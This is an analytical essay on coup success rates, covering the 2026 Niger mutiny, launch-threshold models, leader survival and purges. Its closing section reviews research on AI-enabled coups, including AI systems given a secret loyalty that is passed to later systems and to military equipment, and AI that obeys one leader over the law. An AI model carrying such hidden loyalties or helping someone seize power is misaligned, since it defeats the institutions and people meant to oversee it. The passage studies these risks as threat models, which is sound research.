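Russian forces helped the guard retake the air base. Russia's Africa Corps, a military force under its defense ministry, had its Niger headquarters at the airport and probably 200 to 300 personnel in the country. ABC News' *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta* (2026) reports that the rebels outnumbered the presidential guards sent against them and held out until the Russians intervened on the ground and from the air. The Russian ambassador said Niger had asked for this help, according to allAfrica's *Russia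 Helped Foil Coup in Niger* (2026). He had an interest in publicizing Russia's role, but Niger's military command also thanked the Africa Corps, as Alwihda Info's *le commandement militaire remercie le Corps africain russe* (2026) reports.

An analyst quoted in the headline of allAfrica's *Niger Coup Attempt* (2026) said the "Russians saved the day". That is probably right about the air base, but the rest of the coup seems to have stalled earlier. By late Saturday morning state television was back and a resident near the palace said the shooting there had stopped, while the rebels held the base until the evening. Without Russian help, they might have held it longer, and other units might have reconsidered.

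The failure fits the record on rank, since plotters from outside the political elite succeed only about 29 percent of the time. It also fits Singh's theory, because the rebels never persuaded the rest of the army that they were winning. But it fits the battle view too, because the rebels lost the base when a better-equipped force attacked it. Foreign troops complicate the coordination game because they don't have careers in the local army, so they have less reason to follow whichever side its officers seem to favor. Plotters will find it hard to win over a ruler's foreign defenders with a broadcast.

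## Why is the success rate near one half?

The rebels in Niger chose when to attack, and many other officers with similar grievances have chosen not to attack at all. The success rate covers only the coups that plotters thought worth launching, so it doesn't measure a coup's chances in a random country at a random time. If plotters wait until their chances look good enough, as Qi argues, the success rate depends partly on what they consider good enough.

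### The launch threshold

The launch threshold is the lowest chance of success at which a given group of plotters would act. It depends on the value of success to them (B), the cost of failure (C) and the cost of waiting (D), which is whatever they expect to lose by doing nothing. If their chance of success is p, launching a coup is worth pB − (1 − p)C on average, while waiting is worth −D. They should act when:

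pB − (1 − p)C > −D

p(B + C) > C − D

p > (C − D) / (B + C)

The units don't matter, because doubling all three quantities leaves the threshold unchanged. The values below are made up for illustration.

| Plotters' situation | B | C | D | Launch threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much to lose as to gain | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| Failure would be disastrous | 10 | 30 | 0 | 75% |
| The ruler is about to purge them | 10 | 10 | 6 | 20% |

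Officers who expect a purge will attempt a coup even at poor odds because they stand to lose a lot if they do nothing. Koga (2013), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Leadership Survival and Conflicts in Dictatorships*, explains that removing strong rivals makes a dictator safer in the long run but may provoke them into launching a coup immediately. Qi gives the example of Idi Amin, who overthrew President Milton Obote of Uganda in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his military command.

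If waiting is as bad as failing, the threshold is zero and any chance of success is worth taking. Officers who expect their odds to improve gain by waiting, so their D is negative. Changing D from 0 to −4 in the first row would raise the threshold from 50 to 70 percent.

Qi uses a version of this formula without D, which Gassebner and colleagues had used before. Since B and C are hard to measure, Qi treats them as roughly equal and proposes that plotters probably need at least a 50 percent chance. But being unable to measure B and C is no reason to think they are equal. Qi mentions Jerry Rawlings of Ghana, who faced execution after a failed coup in 1979 until mutinous soldiers freed him. Within three weeks he had overthrown the government, and the deposed leader, General Fred Akuffo, was executed. The stakes were enormous, but it is hard to say whether Rawlings had more to gain or to lose.

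### Equal success rates, unequal security

A country's success rate alone doesn't show how safe its government is from coups, because it leaves out how often coups are attempted. If a fragile country has 20 attempts in fifty years and a secure one has two, and the success rate is 50 percent in both, the fragile country loses ten governments to coups and the secure country loses one.

Different types of regime show a similar pattern. For each type, Qi gives the number of attempts, the success rate and the number of country-years from 1950 to 2023, so we can calculate the rates per 100 country-years.

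| Regime type | Attempts | Attempts per 100 country-years | Success rate | Successful coups per 100 country-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 122 | 2.3 | 51.6% | 1.2 |
| Monarchy | 25 | 2.4 | 56.0% | 1.3 |
| Dominant party | 82 | 3.2 | 53.7% | 1.7 |
| Personalist | 113 | 7.7 | 44.2% | 3.4 |
| Other | 39 | 12.1 | 53.8% | 6.5 |
| Military | 110 | 17.2 | 48.2% | 8.3 |

Military regimes lost power to coups about seven times as often as democracies, but the attempts against them were no more likely to succeed. Chance could explain all the differences in success rates, since a chi-square test gives 2.8 and chance alone would produce about 5 on average.

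Selection could explain this pattern. If governments of one type are harder to overthrow, plotters will find fewer good opportunities, but the coups they do launch may be as likely to succeed as coups elsewhere. Alternatively, officers in a military regime may have more reasons to want a coup, which would make attempts more common there even if all regimes were equally hard to overthrow.

### Capozza's model

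The launch threshold is the lowest chance of success at which plotters will act, so the average chance among attempted coups should normally be higher. If every group waited for at least a 50 percent chance, and the chances of those who acted were spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent, 75 percent of coups would succeed. A success rate of one half would therefore suggest that most thresholds are below 50 percent, or that plotters overestimate their chances.

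Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, a working paper from the research network CESifo, makes an assumption about timing that removes this gap. Coups are "launched, not drawn", and the core group of plotters moves at the first moment when its prospects justify the risk of hanging. Suppose its prospects improve gradually, as one commander after another agrees to help. If the group acts as soon as it reaches its threshold, its chance of success at launch *equals* the threshold. Without a cost of waiting, the success rate is then:

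success rate = C / (B + C)

A success rate of one half would mean that plotters on average have about as much to lose as to gain. Capozza writes that the rate measures "the plotters' own risk–reward ratio" rather than the strength of the regimes they attack. A stronger regime makes plotters wait longer, perhaps forever, but those who do act still have the same odds. Capozza uses this to explain why the rate is near one half and why it has barely moved while attempts have become much rarer.

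The model treats a coup as a coordination problem among elites, who can influence the outcome through arms, command over others and proximity to power. Adding people doesn't help by itself, so "a mass mob is not a small coup". Someone with few weapons can still matter a great deal if they hold high rank or are close to power, and Capozza says the actors with the least firepower have the highest success rate.

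Because the winners purge the losers, Capozza expects undecided officers to act early instead of waiting to benefit from the risks others take. A reputation for savagery therefore helps a faction win support, but only up to a point, because purges also harm whoever carries them out, and a junta that people fear too much is not worth joining. In the extreme case, terror has ruined the state so badly that nobody wants to seize it, and the risk of a coup disappears. In the formula, B falls toward zero and the threshold rises toward 100 percent.

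According to Capozza, selective terror also protects a regime, while indiscriminate terror brings it down. The launch threshold may explain the difference. If a ruler punishes only disloyal officers, loyal ones lose little by waiting. If he punishes people at random, waiting is dangerous for everyone, so even loyal officers may attempt a coup at poor odds.

The data in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* cast doubt on the claim that the number of supporters has no effect on a coup's success. Of the 82 country-years with a coup attempt classed as popular, 71 (87 percent) had a successful one. Coders may be more likely to call a coup popular after it has won, but the number of supporters also matters if crowds can sway officers.

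### Models of attempts and outcomes

A researcher who studies only the coups that happened can misjudge what makes coups succeed, because plotters choose when to act. Suppose presidential guards make coups much harder, so plotters attack guarded palaces only when the guards are on their side. Among the recorded coups, guards would then seem to make no difference.

Selection models like Powell's try to correct for this by estimating attempts and outcomes together. The outcome equation estimates how a coup would fare in each case, including those where nobody attempted one. ρ (rho) is the correlation between the unmeasured influences on attempts and those on outcomes. If plotters respond to advantages that researchers can't measure, such as a secret promise from a key general, ρ should be positive, because those advantages make both attempts and success more likely.

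#### Regime type

Qi fitted a double probit model, which has this structure, to 9,606 country-years from 1950 to 2019. In one version, military and personalist regimes faced significantly more attempts than dominant-party regimes, and coups against military regimes had better underlying odds of success. Yet coups against military regimes actually succeeded at an ordinary rate, which fits the idea that plotters in other regimes waited for unusually good moments. In a second version, which accounted for the time since the last coup, the difference in odds was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

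Contrary to Qi's interpretation, the shortage of significant results in the outcome equation doesn't support selection, the idea that plotters act only when they expect to win. A model that corrects for selection should reveal the differences in regime strength that selection hides. The results may also be insignificant because the sample, fewer than 500 attempts, is too small to detect moderate effects.

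The estimates of ρ don't settle the matter, because Qi's results table and text disagree. The table lists a clearly significant 0.90 for the first version and a borderline 0.39 for the second, but in the text Qi gives 0.71 and calls it insignificant. Qi also describes the effect of previous coups on attempts as negative, but it is positive in the table.

To separate the two equations reliably, the model also needs a variable that affects whether people attempt a coup but not whether it succeeds. Qi uses the number of previous coups, but if Singh is right that past coups shape officers' expectations, this variable belongs in both equations.

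#### Military spending and rival forces

*Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* predicted that better-funded armies would attempt fewer coups but succeed more often when they tried, because money and equipment make an army more capable. The launch threshold leads to the same prediction for a different reason. Contented officers have less to gain from a coup, so they should wait for better odds.

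In Powell's dissertation, higher spending per soldier went with fewer attempts, as expected, but also with a lower chance of success. This could still fit selection if spending makes coups harder and plotters notice. Stronger counterbalancing with rival armed forces cut the estimated chance of success from 69 to 36 percent without clearly reducing attempts. That is harder to explain by selection, because plotters who cared about their odds should have launched fewer coups.

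One possible explanation, using the formula, is that the army sees a new rival force as a threat, which makes waiting worse and so raises D. If B and C are both 10, raising D from 0 to 2.8 lowers the threshold from 50 to 36 percent, so resentful officers might attempt coups that they would once have thought too likely to fail. Alternatively, plotters may fail to predict what the rival force will do. In either case, the strength of the government's defenses would affect the success rate, contrary to Capozza's claim.

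#### A model of who joins

*Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* combines attempts and outcomes differently. In its model, a coup attempt begins whenever success would benefit potential participants. Each of them then gets an imperfect private signal of the regime's strength and joins if the regime looks weak enough. Someone indifferent between joining and staying out must believe that the chance of success is C / (B + C), which is also the launch threshold when plotters lose nothing by waiting.

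But in this model, a bigger reward makes coups *more* likely to succeed, because it persuades more people to join. The simplest version sets C to 1 and measures regime strength on a scale where 0 means a coup always wins and anything above 1 means it always fails. The regime falls if its strength is at most B / (1 + B), where B is the reward. That threshold is 0.5 when the reward is 1 and 0.75 when it is 3. A bigger reward also tempts plotters to start coups with worse odds, which makes success less likely. Real coups probably involve both effects, so it isn't clear how making power more valuable would change the success rate.

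The model assumes that regime strength has no influence on whether plotters attempt a coup, so it can't be used to test whether they wait for a weak regime. It does show that attempts can decline without much change in the success rate even if nobody waits. When the researchers simulated making every country more democratic by one standard deviation, the number of country-years with coups fell from 398 to about 370, while the success rate went from 43.5 to 43.9 percent. The steady success rate since 1950 is therefore weaker evidence for Capozza's explanation than it seems.

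### Do the differences fit?

#### Rank

In the data from Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 76 percent of coups by elite officers succeeded, compared with 29 percent of those by combat officers. If the success rate equals the threshold and waiting costs nothing, these figures imply how much each group had at stake:

C / B = success rate / (1 − success rate)

elite officers: 0.764 / 0.236 = 3.2

combat officers: 0.290 / 0.710 = 0.4

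The elite figure seems reasonable. A defense minister already has power and money, so he gains less from a successful coup than a captain would and has more to lose if it fails. It is harder to believe that combat officers would lose less than half as much from failure as they would gain from success, since they too may face prison or death. They might have more to fear from waiting. With B and C both at 10, a D of 4.2 would give a threshold of 29 percent. Or they might be bad at judging their chances.

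The formula can fit both groups, but it could fit almost any success rate with suitable values of B, C and D. To test the theory properly, someone would have to estimate the stakes separately, for instance from how earlier plotters fared, and then check whether those estimates predict the success rate.

Capozza's claim about firepower fits the data on rank only if "firepower" means troops under direct command. If it includes all the troops plotters could give orders to, the most successful plotters had the most firepower.

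The split by rank also suggests that the overall figure is partly an accident of who attempts coups. Elite officers led 40 percent of the attempts in this dataset:

0.40 × 76.4 + 0.60 × 29.0 = 48 percent

If elite officers had led 60 percent of the coup attempts and each group had kept its success rate, the overall rate would have been 57 percent. Neither group's rate is close to one half, so the average can be near one half without the stakes being evenly balanced for either group.

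#### Countries and periods

Most of the variation between countries could be luck, but Venezuela's 13 failures in 13 attempts are hard to explain if the plotters were careful. Even if each attempt had just a 20 percent chance of success, all 13 would fail only about 5 percent of the time. The Venezuelan plotters must have been willing to act on very low odds or badly misjudged their chances, and the outcomes alone don't show which.

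Changes over time provide another test. If sanctions made power less valuable to coup leaders after the Cold War, their threshold should have risen. With C at 10, cutting B from 10 to 7 raises it from 50 to 59 percent. In Powell and Thyne's data, 58 percent of attempts from 2003 to 2023 succeeded, compared with 49 percent before that. This fits the prediction, but a difference of this size would be unsurprising even if the underlying rate hadn't changed. By the same reasoning, weaker penalties since 2020 should have lowered the threshold, yet 12 of the 19 attempts since that year succeeded (63 percent). That is too few attempts to be strong evidence against the theory.

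Selection therefore doesn't guarantee a stable success rate. The rate would stay stable if coups became rarer because there were fewer good opportunities, but it should have risen if they became rarer because plotters had less to gain or more to lose.

### Overconfidence, bad information and sudden openings

Plotters act on their own estimate of their chances. If they require a 70 percent chance of success but overestimate their chances by 20 points, they will launch coups that actually have a 50 percent chance. We therefore can't tell from the success rate alone whether plotters are overconfident or judge their chances correctly and accept even odds.

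Bad information can have the same effect even if plotters are not optimistic. Suppose 100 groups have a 40 percent chance of success and another 100 have a 60 percent chance. In each set, half the groups overestimate their chances by 20 percentage points and half underestimate them by 20. Each group requires an estimated chance of at least 60 percent before it acts. Only the groups that overestimate their chances would then act, and on average half of their attempts would succeed.

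| True chance | Believed chance | Groups | Do they act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20% | 50 | No |
| 40% | 60% | 50 | Yes |
| 60% | 40% | 50 | No |
| 60% | 80% | 50 | Yes |

The 200 groups' estimates are correct on average, but the 100 that act are the ones that overestimated their chances. On average, those 100 put their chance of success at 70 percent, and only 50 percent succeed. Sensible plotters would lower their estimates to allow for this, but they rarely get enough practice to learn by how much.

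In the simulations in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change*, better information hardly changed the success rate. Making information more reliable by one standard deviation raised the number of successes from 173 to 173.4. Mainly, fewer people joined coups that went on to fail, and the number of failed coups with wide support fell from three to about one. But in the model, information doesn't affect whether anyone attempts a coup, so the simulations leave out the kind of mistake in the table above.

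Capozza's timing assumption best fits conspiracies that grow slowly. Other coups depend on a sudden opening, such as mass protests that split the army. If an opening raises the plotters' chance from 20 to 80 percent overnight, a group with a 50 percent threshold will act at 80 percent, and its success rate will overstate its threshold. A sudden threat has the opposite effect, because it pushes plotters to act when their odds are bad. If half of all coups followed openings and had an 80 percent chance, and the other half were desperate attempts with a 20 percent chance, half would succeed overall even though no plotters faced even odds.

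Governments also influence which coups take place. A ruler who expects to lose may negotiate or resign, and one who discovers a weak conspiracy can arrest its members. If both sides can see who would win, the weaker side has good reason to give way before an open fight. The coups that happen would then tend to be ones with uncertain outcomes, which would push the success rate toward one half regardless of what plotters have at stake.

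### Is one half a result of the coding rules?

Coding rules affect the success rate. Including plots, for example, lowers the Cline Center's rate from 53.6 to 40.7 percent. A list of overt attempts fits the theory most closely, because the launch threshold concerns the decision to act openly. But coding rules can't easily explain why several lists come so close to one half.

The data behind *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* are even more sensitive to this choice. The researchers class 198 of their 839 country-years with coup activity as weak because the Cline Center labeled them conspiratorial, and every one of these failed. Without them, the success rate rises from 45 percent to nearly 59:

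376 / (839 − 198) = 58.7 percent

A conspiracy that succeeded would have been labeled a realized coup, so the conspiracy label nearly guarantees failure and can't be a neutral measure of how many people took part. Removing the 198 conspiracies is reasonable when calculating a success rate for overt attempts, but using them as evidence that small coups fail would be circular.

These choices also affect what the success rate implies about plotters' motives. If the rate equals C / (B + C), a rate of 40.7 percent means that plotters lose about 0.7 times as much from failure as they gain from success, while 58.7 percent means they lose about 1.4 times as much. Counting failures missing from the record would lower the estimate further. So even if Capozza's theory is right, we can't tell from the record whether the average plotter has more to gain or more to lose.

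## What happens after a coup succeeds or fails?

What plotters gain from a coup depends partly on how long they can expect to stay in power, which the success rate doesn't measure. Under the seven-day rule, a junta that collapses in its second week counts as a success, just like Muammar Gaddafi's 1969 takeover of Libya, which he ruled for 42 years. Failed coups are also counted alike, although a ruler who survives one may fall to a second attempt within weeks or may use the failure to tighten his hold on power.

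### How long coup leaders last

Zhu (2024) calculates in *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival* that leaders who came to power in coups stayed for about 5.4 years on average. Leaders who extended their rule through self-coups stayed for about 10.8 years, counted from the day their original term should have ended.

About half of all leaders who take power irregularly also lose it irregularly. Zhu takes the figures from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders. Between 1945 and 2015, 158 of 308 irregular entrants (51 percent) left that way, compared with 14.5 percent of leaders who took office under the normal rules. Zhu doesn't report how many of the 158 fell to another coup, but coups account for 246 of the 374 irregular exits in the dataset (66 percent). If the same share applies to irregular entrants:

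0.51 × 0.66 = 34 percent

So another coup probably removed about a third of them. This is only a rough estimate for coup leaders, because irregular entrants also include rebels and others. For comparison, *The Rise Predicts the Fall* (Sudduth and Bell 2018) lists 773 leaders of non-democratic governments since 1950, of whom 149 (19 percent) lost power in a coup.

Sudduth and Bell argue that a leader's hold on power after a coup depends partly on whether he overthrew the whole regime or only replaced a colleague at the top. Overthrowing a regime shows everyone that he has strong and loyal supporters, while replacing a colleague mainly shows that the ruling group is divided. In their estimates, leaders who replaced the regime were three to five times less likely to lose power by force than those who rose irregularly within an existing regime. The advantage faded with time, and it did not protect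 them from assassins or from rivals within their own circle. The comparison also includes leaders who did not come to power through coups. Some in the first group were victorious rebels, and nearly half of the second group were leaders whom a government chose in a crisis, for example after an assassination.

#### Coups and self-coups

Zhu also compares the risk of forced removal for 141 coup leaders and 72 self-coup leaders. After adjusting for income, growth, population, democracy, political violence and the leader's age, coup leaders faced 2.42 times the risk that self-coup leaders did at any given time. The margin of error runs from about 1.5 to 4.0, so it is fairly clear that coup leaders faced a higher risk, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

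Zhu's explanation is that a self-coup causes less disruption because it leaves most of the ruling group in place and nobody doubts who will be in charge. After a coup, even the winners may not know who will lead. Chile's military leaders planned to rotate the presidency after their coup in 1973, but General Augusto Pinochet consolidated power and stayed in office until 1990.

Another explanation is that self-coup leaders were stronger to begin with. Most had already survived a full term when Zhu began measuring how long they lasted, while the coup leaders were new. So some of the difference may come from who attempts a self-coup rather than from the self-coup itself.

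### How many attempts lead to lasting power?

Zhu doesn't give the share of coup leaders still in power after one, five or ten years, so we have to estimate it from the average. Zhu appears to count only takeovers that lasted at least six months, which means that leaders who got that far stayed another 4.9 years on average. If their risk of losing power was constant from then on, the share still in power *t* years after the coup is e^(−(t − 0.5)/4.9):

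one year: e^(−0.5/4.9) = 90 percent

five years: e^(−4.5/4.9) = 40 percent

ten years: e^(−9.5/4.9) = 14 percent

To turn these into shares of all attempts, we also need to know how many coups lasted six months. Powell and Thyne's update has 245 successes in 491 attempts, but Zhu's comparison includes only 141 coup leaders. Some of the other leaders may have fallen within six months, and some may be missing for other reasons. The table therefore gives a high and a low estimate for coups. The last column applies the same method to self-coups, using Zhu's success rate of 77 percent.

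| Time since the takeover | Coups, if all 245 lasted six months | Coups, if only 141 did | Self-coups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 45% | 26% | 73% |
| Five years | 20% | 11% | 50% |
| Ten years | 7% | 4% | 31% |

Between one in nine and one in five coup attempts installed a leader who was still in power five years later. In about half of self-coup attempts, the leader was still in power after five years.

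The assumption of constant risk is probably wrong, because Zhu found that coup leaders were most likely to fall soon after taking over. If half of those who passed six months lasted one more year on average and the other half lasted 8.8 more years, the overall average would be the same. But only 31 percent would still be in power five years after the coup, instead of 40 percent. The share still in power after ten years would rise slightly, from 14 to 17 percent.

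The estimates are also for individual leaders, who are not always the plotters. Zhu counts whoever formally took over, who can be a civilian chosen by the officers. A regime can also outlast its first leader. *Putsch for Democracy*, a draft paper by Goemans and Marinov (2008), measured the time from each successful coup to the next competitive election. The average was eight years, even though the count restarted whenever another coup came first.

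Their data also offer a rough check on the 5.4-year average. The number of coup leaders in office at any one time should be about the number of successful coups per year times the average stay. Goemans and Marinov list 233 successful coups from 1960 to 2004, or 5.2 a year:

5.2 × 5.4 = 28 countries

By their count, the actual number peaked at 42 in 1976 and fell to 21 by 2004, so an average of 28 is plausible.

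### Elections after coups

Competitive elections followed within five years of 20 percent of successful coups before 1991 and 68 percent after 1991, according to the same draft. Goemans and Marinov call an election competitive if it allows opposition candidates and parties and if the country's real leader could lose office. They exclude Jordan's parliamentary elections, for example, because the king keeps his power whatever the result.

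The later figure may rest on very few cases. The draft reports 202 coups, 48 of which led to elections within five years. These totals fit the two percentages only if about 16 of the coups took place after 1991. With 11 elections after 16 coups, the range would be 44 to 86 percent, wide but still far above 20 percent. Later versions of the research show the same pattern. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012) gives a figure of two-thirds for the period after 1991. Pew Research Center, citing the article published in 2014, reports that elections followed about a quarter of coups during the Cold War and most coups since.

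An election doesn't always remove the people who staged the coup. After 1991 the coup's leader was out of power following 65 percent of these elections, compared with 79 percent before. Multiplying by the shares of coups that led to elections gives a rough idea of how often a coup led within five years to an election that left its leader out of power:

before 1991: 0.20 × 0.79 = 16 percent

after 1991: 0.68 × 0.65 = 44 percent

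If that is right, the five-year estimates in the table are probably too high for recent coups, because Zhu's average covers both periods. But elections can also help a coup leader stay in power, as in Chad and Gabon.

#### Why would plotters give up power?

Goemans and Marinov explain the change with a simple model. Plotters have a chance α of seizing power and, if they succeed, a chance β of keeping it without elections. Keeping power is worth 1 to them and losing it is worth 0, so trying to keep it is worth β on average. Holding elections is worth m, which is higher the closer the voters' preferences are to their own. If leaving the old government in place is worth q, they launch a coup when:

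α × (the larger of β and m) > q

Suppose α = 0.5, β = 0.8, m = 0.4 and q = 0.3, values made up for illustration. The coup is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, which is more than q, so the plotters attempt it and then try to keep power. If foreign donors threaten to cut off aid to any junta that doesn't hold elections, and this lowers β to 0.3, elections become the better choice after a coup. But the coup is then worth only 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, so the plotters don't attempt it. A group with m = 0.7 would still attempt a coup, since 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and would then hold elections.

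Pressure from donors can therefore raise the share of coups that lead to elections, both by changing what some juntas do and by discouraging the plotters who would have most disliked an election. Goemans (2014), in *A coup for democracy?*, uses the second effect to explain why there are fewer coups. Coup leaders can also give up office fairly comfortably. Before scheduling elections after his 2010 coup in Niger, General Salou Djibo secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters.

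After the Cold War, countries that depended more on Western aid held elections sooner after coups, as the model predicts. Goemans and Marinov found no such link between 1960 and 1990. They doubt that outsiders have as much influence over whether a coup succeeds as over whether elections follow, because most coups end too quickly for foreign governments to intervene. This is consistent with the record since the Cold War, when coup attempts fell sharply without a clear change in the success rate.

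#### Reactions at home and abroad

Thyne, Powell and colleagues (2018), in *Even Generals Need Friends*, argue that governments that take power in a coup fall sooner when domestic and foreign groups react with hostility. They found tentative evidence that the reactions of individual states mattered most during the Cold War, and those of international organizations afterward. The reason may be that a junta that lost one superpower's support during the Cold War could turn to the other, while juntas now have fewer alternatives.

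It is hard to tell whether foreign condemnation helps bring juntas down, because governments may condemn a junta more readily when it already looks weak and accept one that seems likely to last. A junta that fell soon after widespread condemnation might have fallen anyway.

### The coup trap

Countries that have had one coup are more likely to have another, a pattern known as the coup trap. The term comes from *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power* (Londregan and Poole, 1990), which studied 121 countries from 1950 to 1982. Poverty makes coups more likely, and coups might also cause poverty, so Londregan and Poole estimated the two effects together. They still found that a coup raised the likelihood of further coups, but they found little evidence that coups slowed income growth.

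Gassebner and colleagues found the same pattern across all attempts, successful and failed. In their data, 14 percent of attempts came in a year when the same country had already had one. If attempts happened at random, at the world average rate of 4 per 100 country-years, the share would be about 2 percent. Even at the rate for military regimes, about 17 per 100 country-years, it would be 8 percent.

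Coups may cluster this way because one coup makes the next easier, for example by showing officers that they can organize one, or because some countries have lasting problems that keep causing coups. Both explanations can produce the same pattern of coup dates.

Gassebner and colleagues tried to separate the effect of past coups from that of a country's permanent features by comparing each country only with itself at other times. In this comparison, having ever had a coup was no longer a robust predictor of another. This is only weak evidence against the coup trap, because a country can change from never having had a coup to having had one only once. The time since the last coup was still a predictor in most of their models. Recent coups therefore do seem to be followed by a period of higher risk, beyond what a country's permanent features would explain, although the same temporary crisis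 could have caused both coups.

### Purges after failed coups

A failed coup can strengthen the ruler who survives it. It exposes some of his enemies and gives him an excuse to remove others. Koga (the Sudduth of Sudduth and Bell) argues that any coup, successful or not, temporarily makes it harder for elites to coordinate against the ruler, which gives him a chance to consolidate power. Koga found strong support for this theory in data on military purges under 438 dictators between 1969 and 2003.

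Easton and Siverson (2018) found in *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* that authoritarian leaders who carried out harsher purges after a failed coup stayed in power longer. Purges didn't help democratic leaders stay longer, and changes in military spending didn't help either kind of leader. But a harsh purge requires firm control of the police and army, so some of the authoritarian leaders may have lasted longer because they were already strong.

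A purge can also keep a ruler in power without ending the attempts against him. After members of Gaddafi's ruling council tried to overthrow him in 1975, he cut the council from twelve members to five and later abolished it. He still faced coup attempts in 1980 and 1993, but both failed.

#### Turkey after July 2016

President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's response to the failed coup in Turkey went far beyond the soldiers who took part. By November 2017 the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people in what Pew Research Center calls a sweeping crackdown on dissent. In April 2017, during a state of emergency, voters narrowly approved constitutional changes that greatly increased the president's powers. Erdoğan then won the elections of 2018 and 2023.

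This looks like a clear case of a ruler using a failed coup to consolidate power, but it is weaker evidence that the purge prevented another coup. None of the 19 attempts worldwide since 2020 took place in Turkey, but attempts there were already infrequent. A country that averages one attempt every ten years has about a 37 percent chance of going ten years without one. Erdoğan had also spent more than a decade before 2016 reducing the army's political power, so he might have been safe from another attempt even without 50,000 arrests.

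### Does failure make another attempt more likely?

A failed coup should raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of another attempt in the next few years. It shows that some insiders were angry enough to act and thought they could win. The clustering of attempts also supports a higher estimate, although Gassebner and colleagues didn't examine failed coups separately.

It is much less clear whether a failed coup itself causes further attempts. A purge removes people who might have tried again, but it can also make officers who fear they will be next more willing to attempt a coup. Gassebner and colleagues found that countries with purges had more coup attempts, while Easton and Siverson found that leaders who purged stayed in power longer. Both could be true if purges provoke attempts but make them easier to defeat. Rulers may also purge more when they face more plots.

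Most likely, the risk of another coup stays high for a while after one fails, but a ruler who controls the security forces can reduce it. I would not put a number on the net effect, because none of these studies compares countries after a failed coup with similar countries where nobody attempted one.

### The odds over repeated attempts

A government has to defeat every coup, while its opponents need only one success. If each attempt has the same chance of success p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

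1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at one half, three attempts give:

1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 percent

If each coup attempt independently has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 percent after two attempts and 97 percent after five. Even if most attempts fail, a government that faces enough of them will probably fall.

Real attempts are not independent, however. For Venezuela's 13 attempts, the formula gives a 99.99 percent chance of at least one success, yet all of them failed. One reason this can happen is that the odds differ from country to country and persist over time. Suppose half of all governments are weak, so that each coup against them has an 80 percent chance, and half are strong, so that each has a 20 percent chance. The first attempt against an unknown government then succeeds half the time. But governments that survive it are mostly strong ones, so the second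 attempt has only a 32 percent chance and the third about 24 percent:

1 − (0.50 × 0.68 × 0.76) = 74 percent

That is well below 87.5 percent, even though nobody in this example has learned anything or changed tactics. Each failure is evidence that the government was already hard to overthrow.

Both sides can learn from a failed coup. The surviving ruler knows more about which units are loyal and can replace commanders, move weapons or create a new guard. Plotters can learn which units joined and which mistakes to avoid. Nobody seems to have measured which side learns more. The ruler often has the advantage because he keeps the state's resources, while the defeated plotters may be dead, in prison or abroad. The next attempt may therefore have to come from people with no experience of the last one.

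The order of attempts matters too, because the best-placed plotters may act first. Suppose a defense minister tries first and, if he fails, two groups of combat officers try later. If each attempt has the average odds for its leader's rank (76 percent for elite officers and 29 percent for combat officers), the chance that at least one of the three succeeds is:

1 − (0.24 × 0.71 × 0.71) = 88 percent

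Assuming that all three had the minister's odds would give 99 percent. Once the minister has failed, the chance that at least one of the other two attempts succeeds is only about 50 percent.

The number of attempts also depends on what happens to people who fail. Zhu notes that leaders who fail at a self-coup generally suffer less than failed coup plotters. Those who remain in office can try again with the powers they already had, whereas an officer whose coup fails rarely gets a second chance.

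## Would the historical rate hold for people who seize power with AI?

Most of the failed coups described so far failed because presidential guards fought back, commanders waited to see who was winning, crowds slowed the troops, or an ally sent soldiers. Someone who could replace many of those people with AI systems would face better or worse odds, depending mainly on whether that person already runs the government.

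### Coups without accomplices

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the most detailed case that AI would help plotters. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. They consider AI better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and able to run robots that could replace soldiers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the systems AI companies use internally, also argues that a small group with such AI could do what used to take many conspirators.

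Davidson and colleagues expect the need for accomplices to disappear in three ways:

- **Singular loyalty:** AI systems in the army or government openly obey one person. For example, a president insists during an arms race that military robots follow their commander-in-chief. The developers train them to obey both the president and the law, but never settle which comes first.
- **Secret loyalty:** The systems seem to serve an institution but really serve someone else. The head of an AI company could have its internal AI build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems, which would pass it on until it reached military equipment.
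- **Exclusive access:** A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves. They use it to plan, to persuade, to hack other people's weapons or to build their own in secret.

All of this requires AI far more capable than what existed when they wrote in April 2025. They are not describing an officer who asks a chatbot for advice. They also make no claim about how many people would want to seize power with AI this advanced.

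### What they take from past coups

Davidson and colleagues argue that plotters might need only a fraction of an automated army. They cite three coups by tiny forces: 150 soldiers in Gabon, 60 in Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and 10 in Ghana in 1981. Gabon is a poor example because French troops restored President Léon M'Ba within days, so the coup failed under the seven-day rule. It also took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as they state. Small groups did win in the other two cases, but we can't tell how often such groups succeed without knowing how many tried and failed.

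Davidson made the argument more precise in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. He said a secretly loyal 10 percent of a force would be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a crisis. This follows from Singh's theory that soldiers side with whoever they expect to win. But Davidson's condition is hard to meet, because a small force can also defeat a coup. In Niger in August 2026, the presidential guard and at most a few hundred Russians defeated one.

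Davidson also said that mature democracies have been "pretty robust to military coups" but less robust to self-coups. His examples are Hungary and Venezuela, where elected leaders removed the checks on their power step by step. AI could help such a leader outmaneuver opponents and could replace officials who might balk at his orders. Rozenshtein's *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) makes a similar argument about American presidents, whose earlier expansions of power still ran into human limits.

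If heads of government are the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup, one half is too low a starting estimate of success, because self-coups have succeeded about four times in five without AI.

### How AI would affect the causes of failure

#### Units that stay loyal

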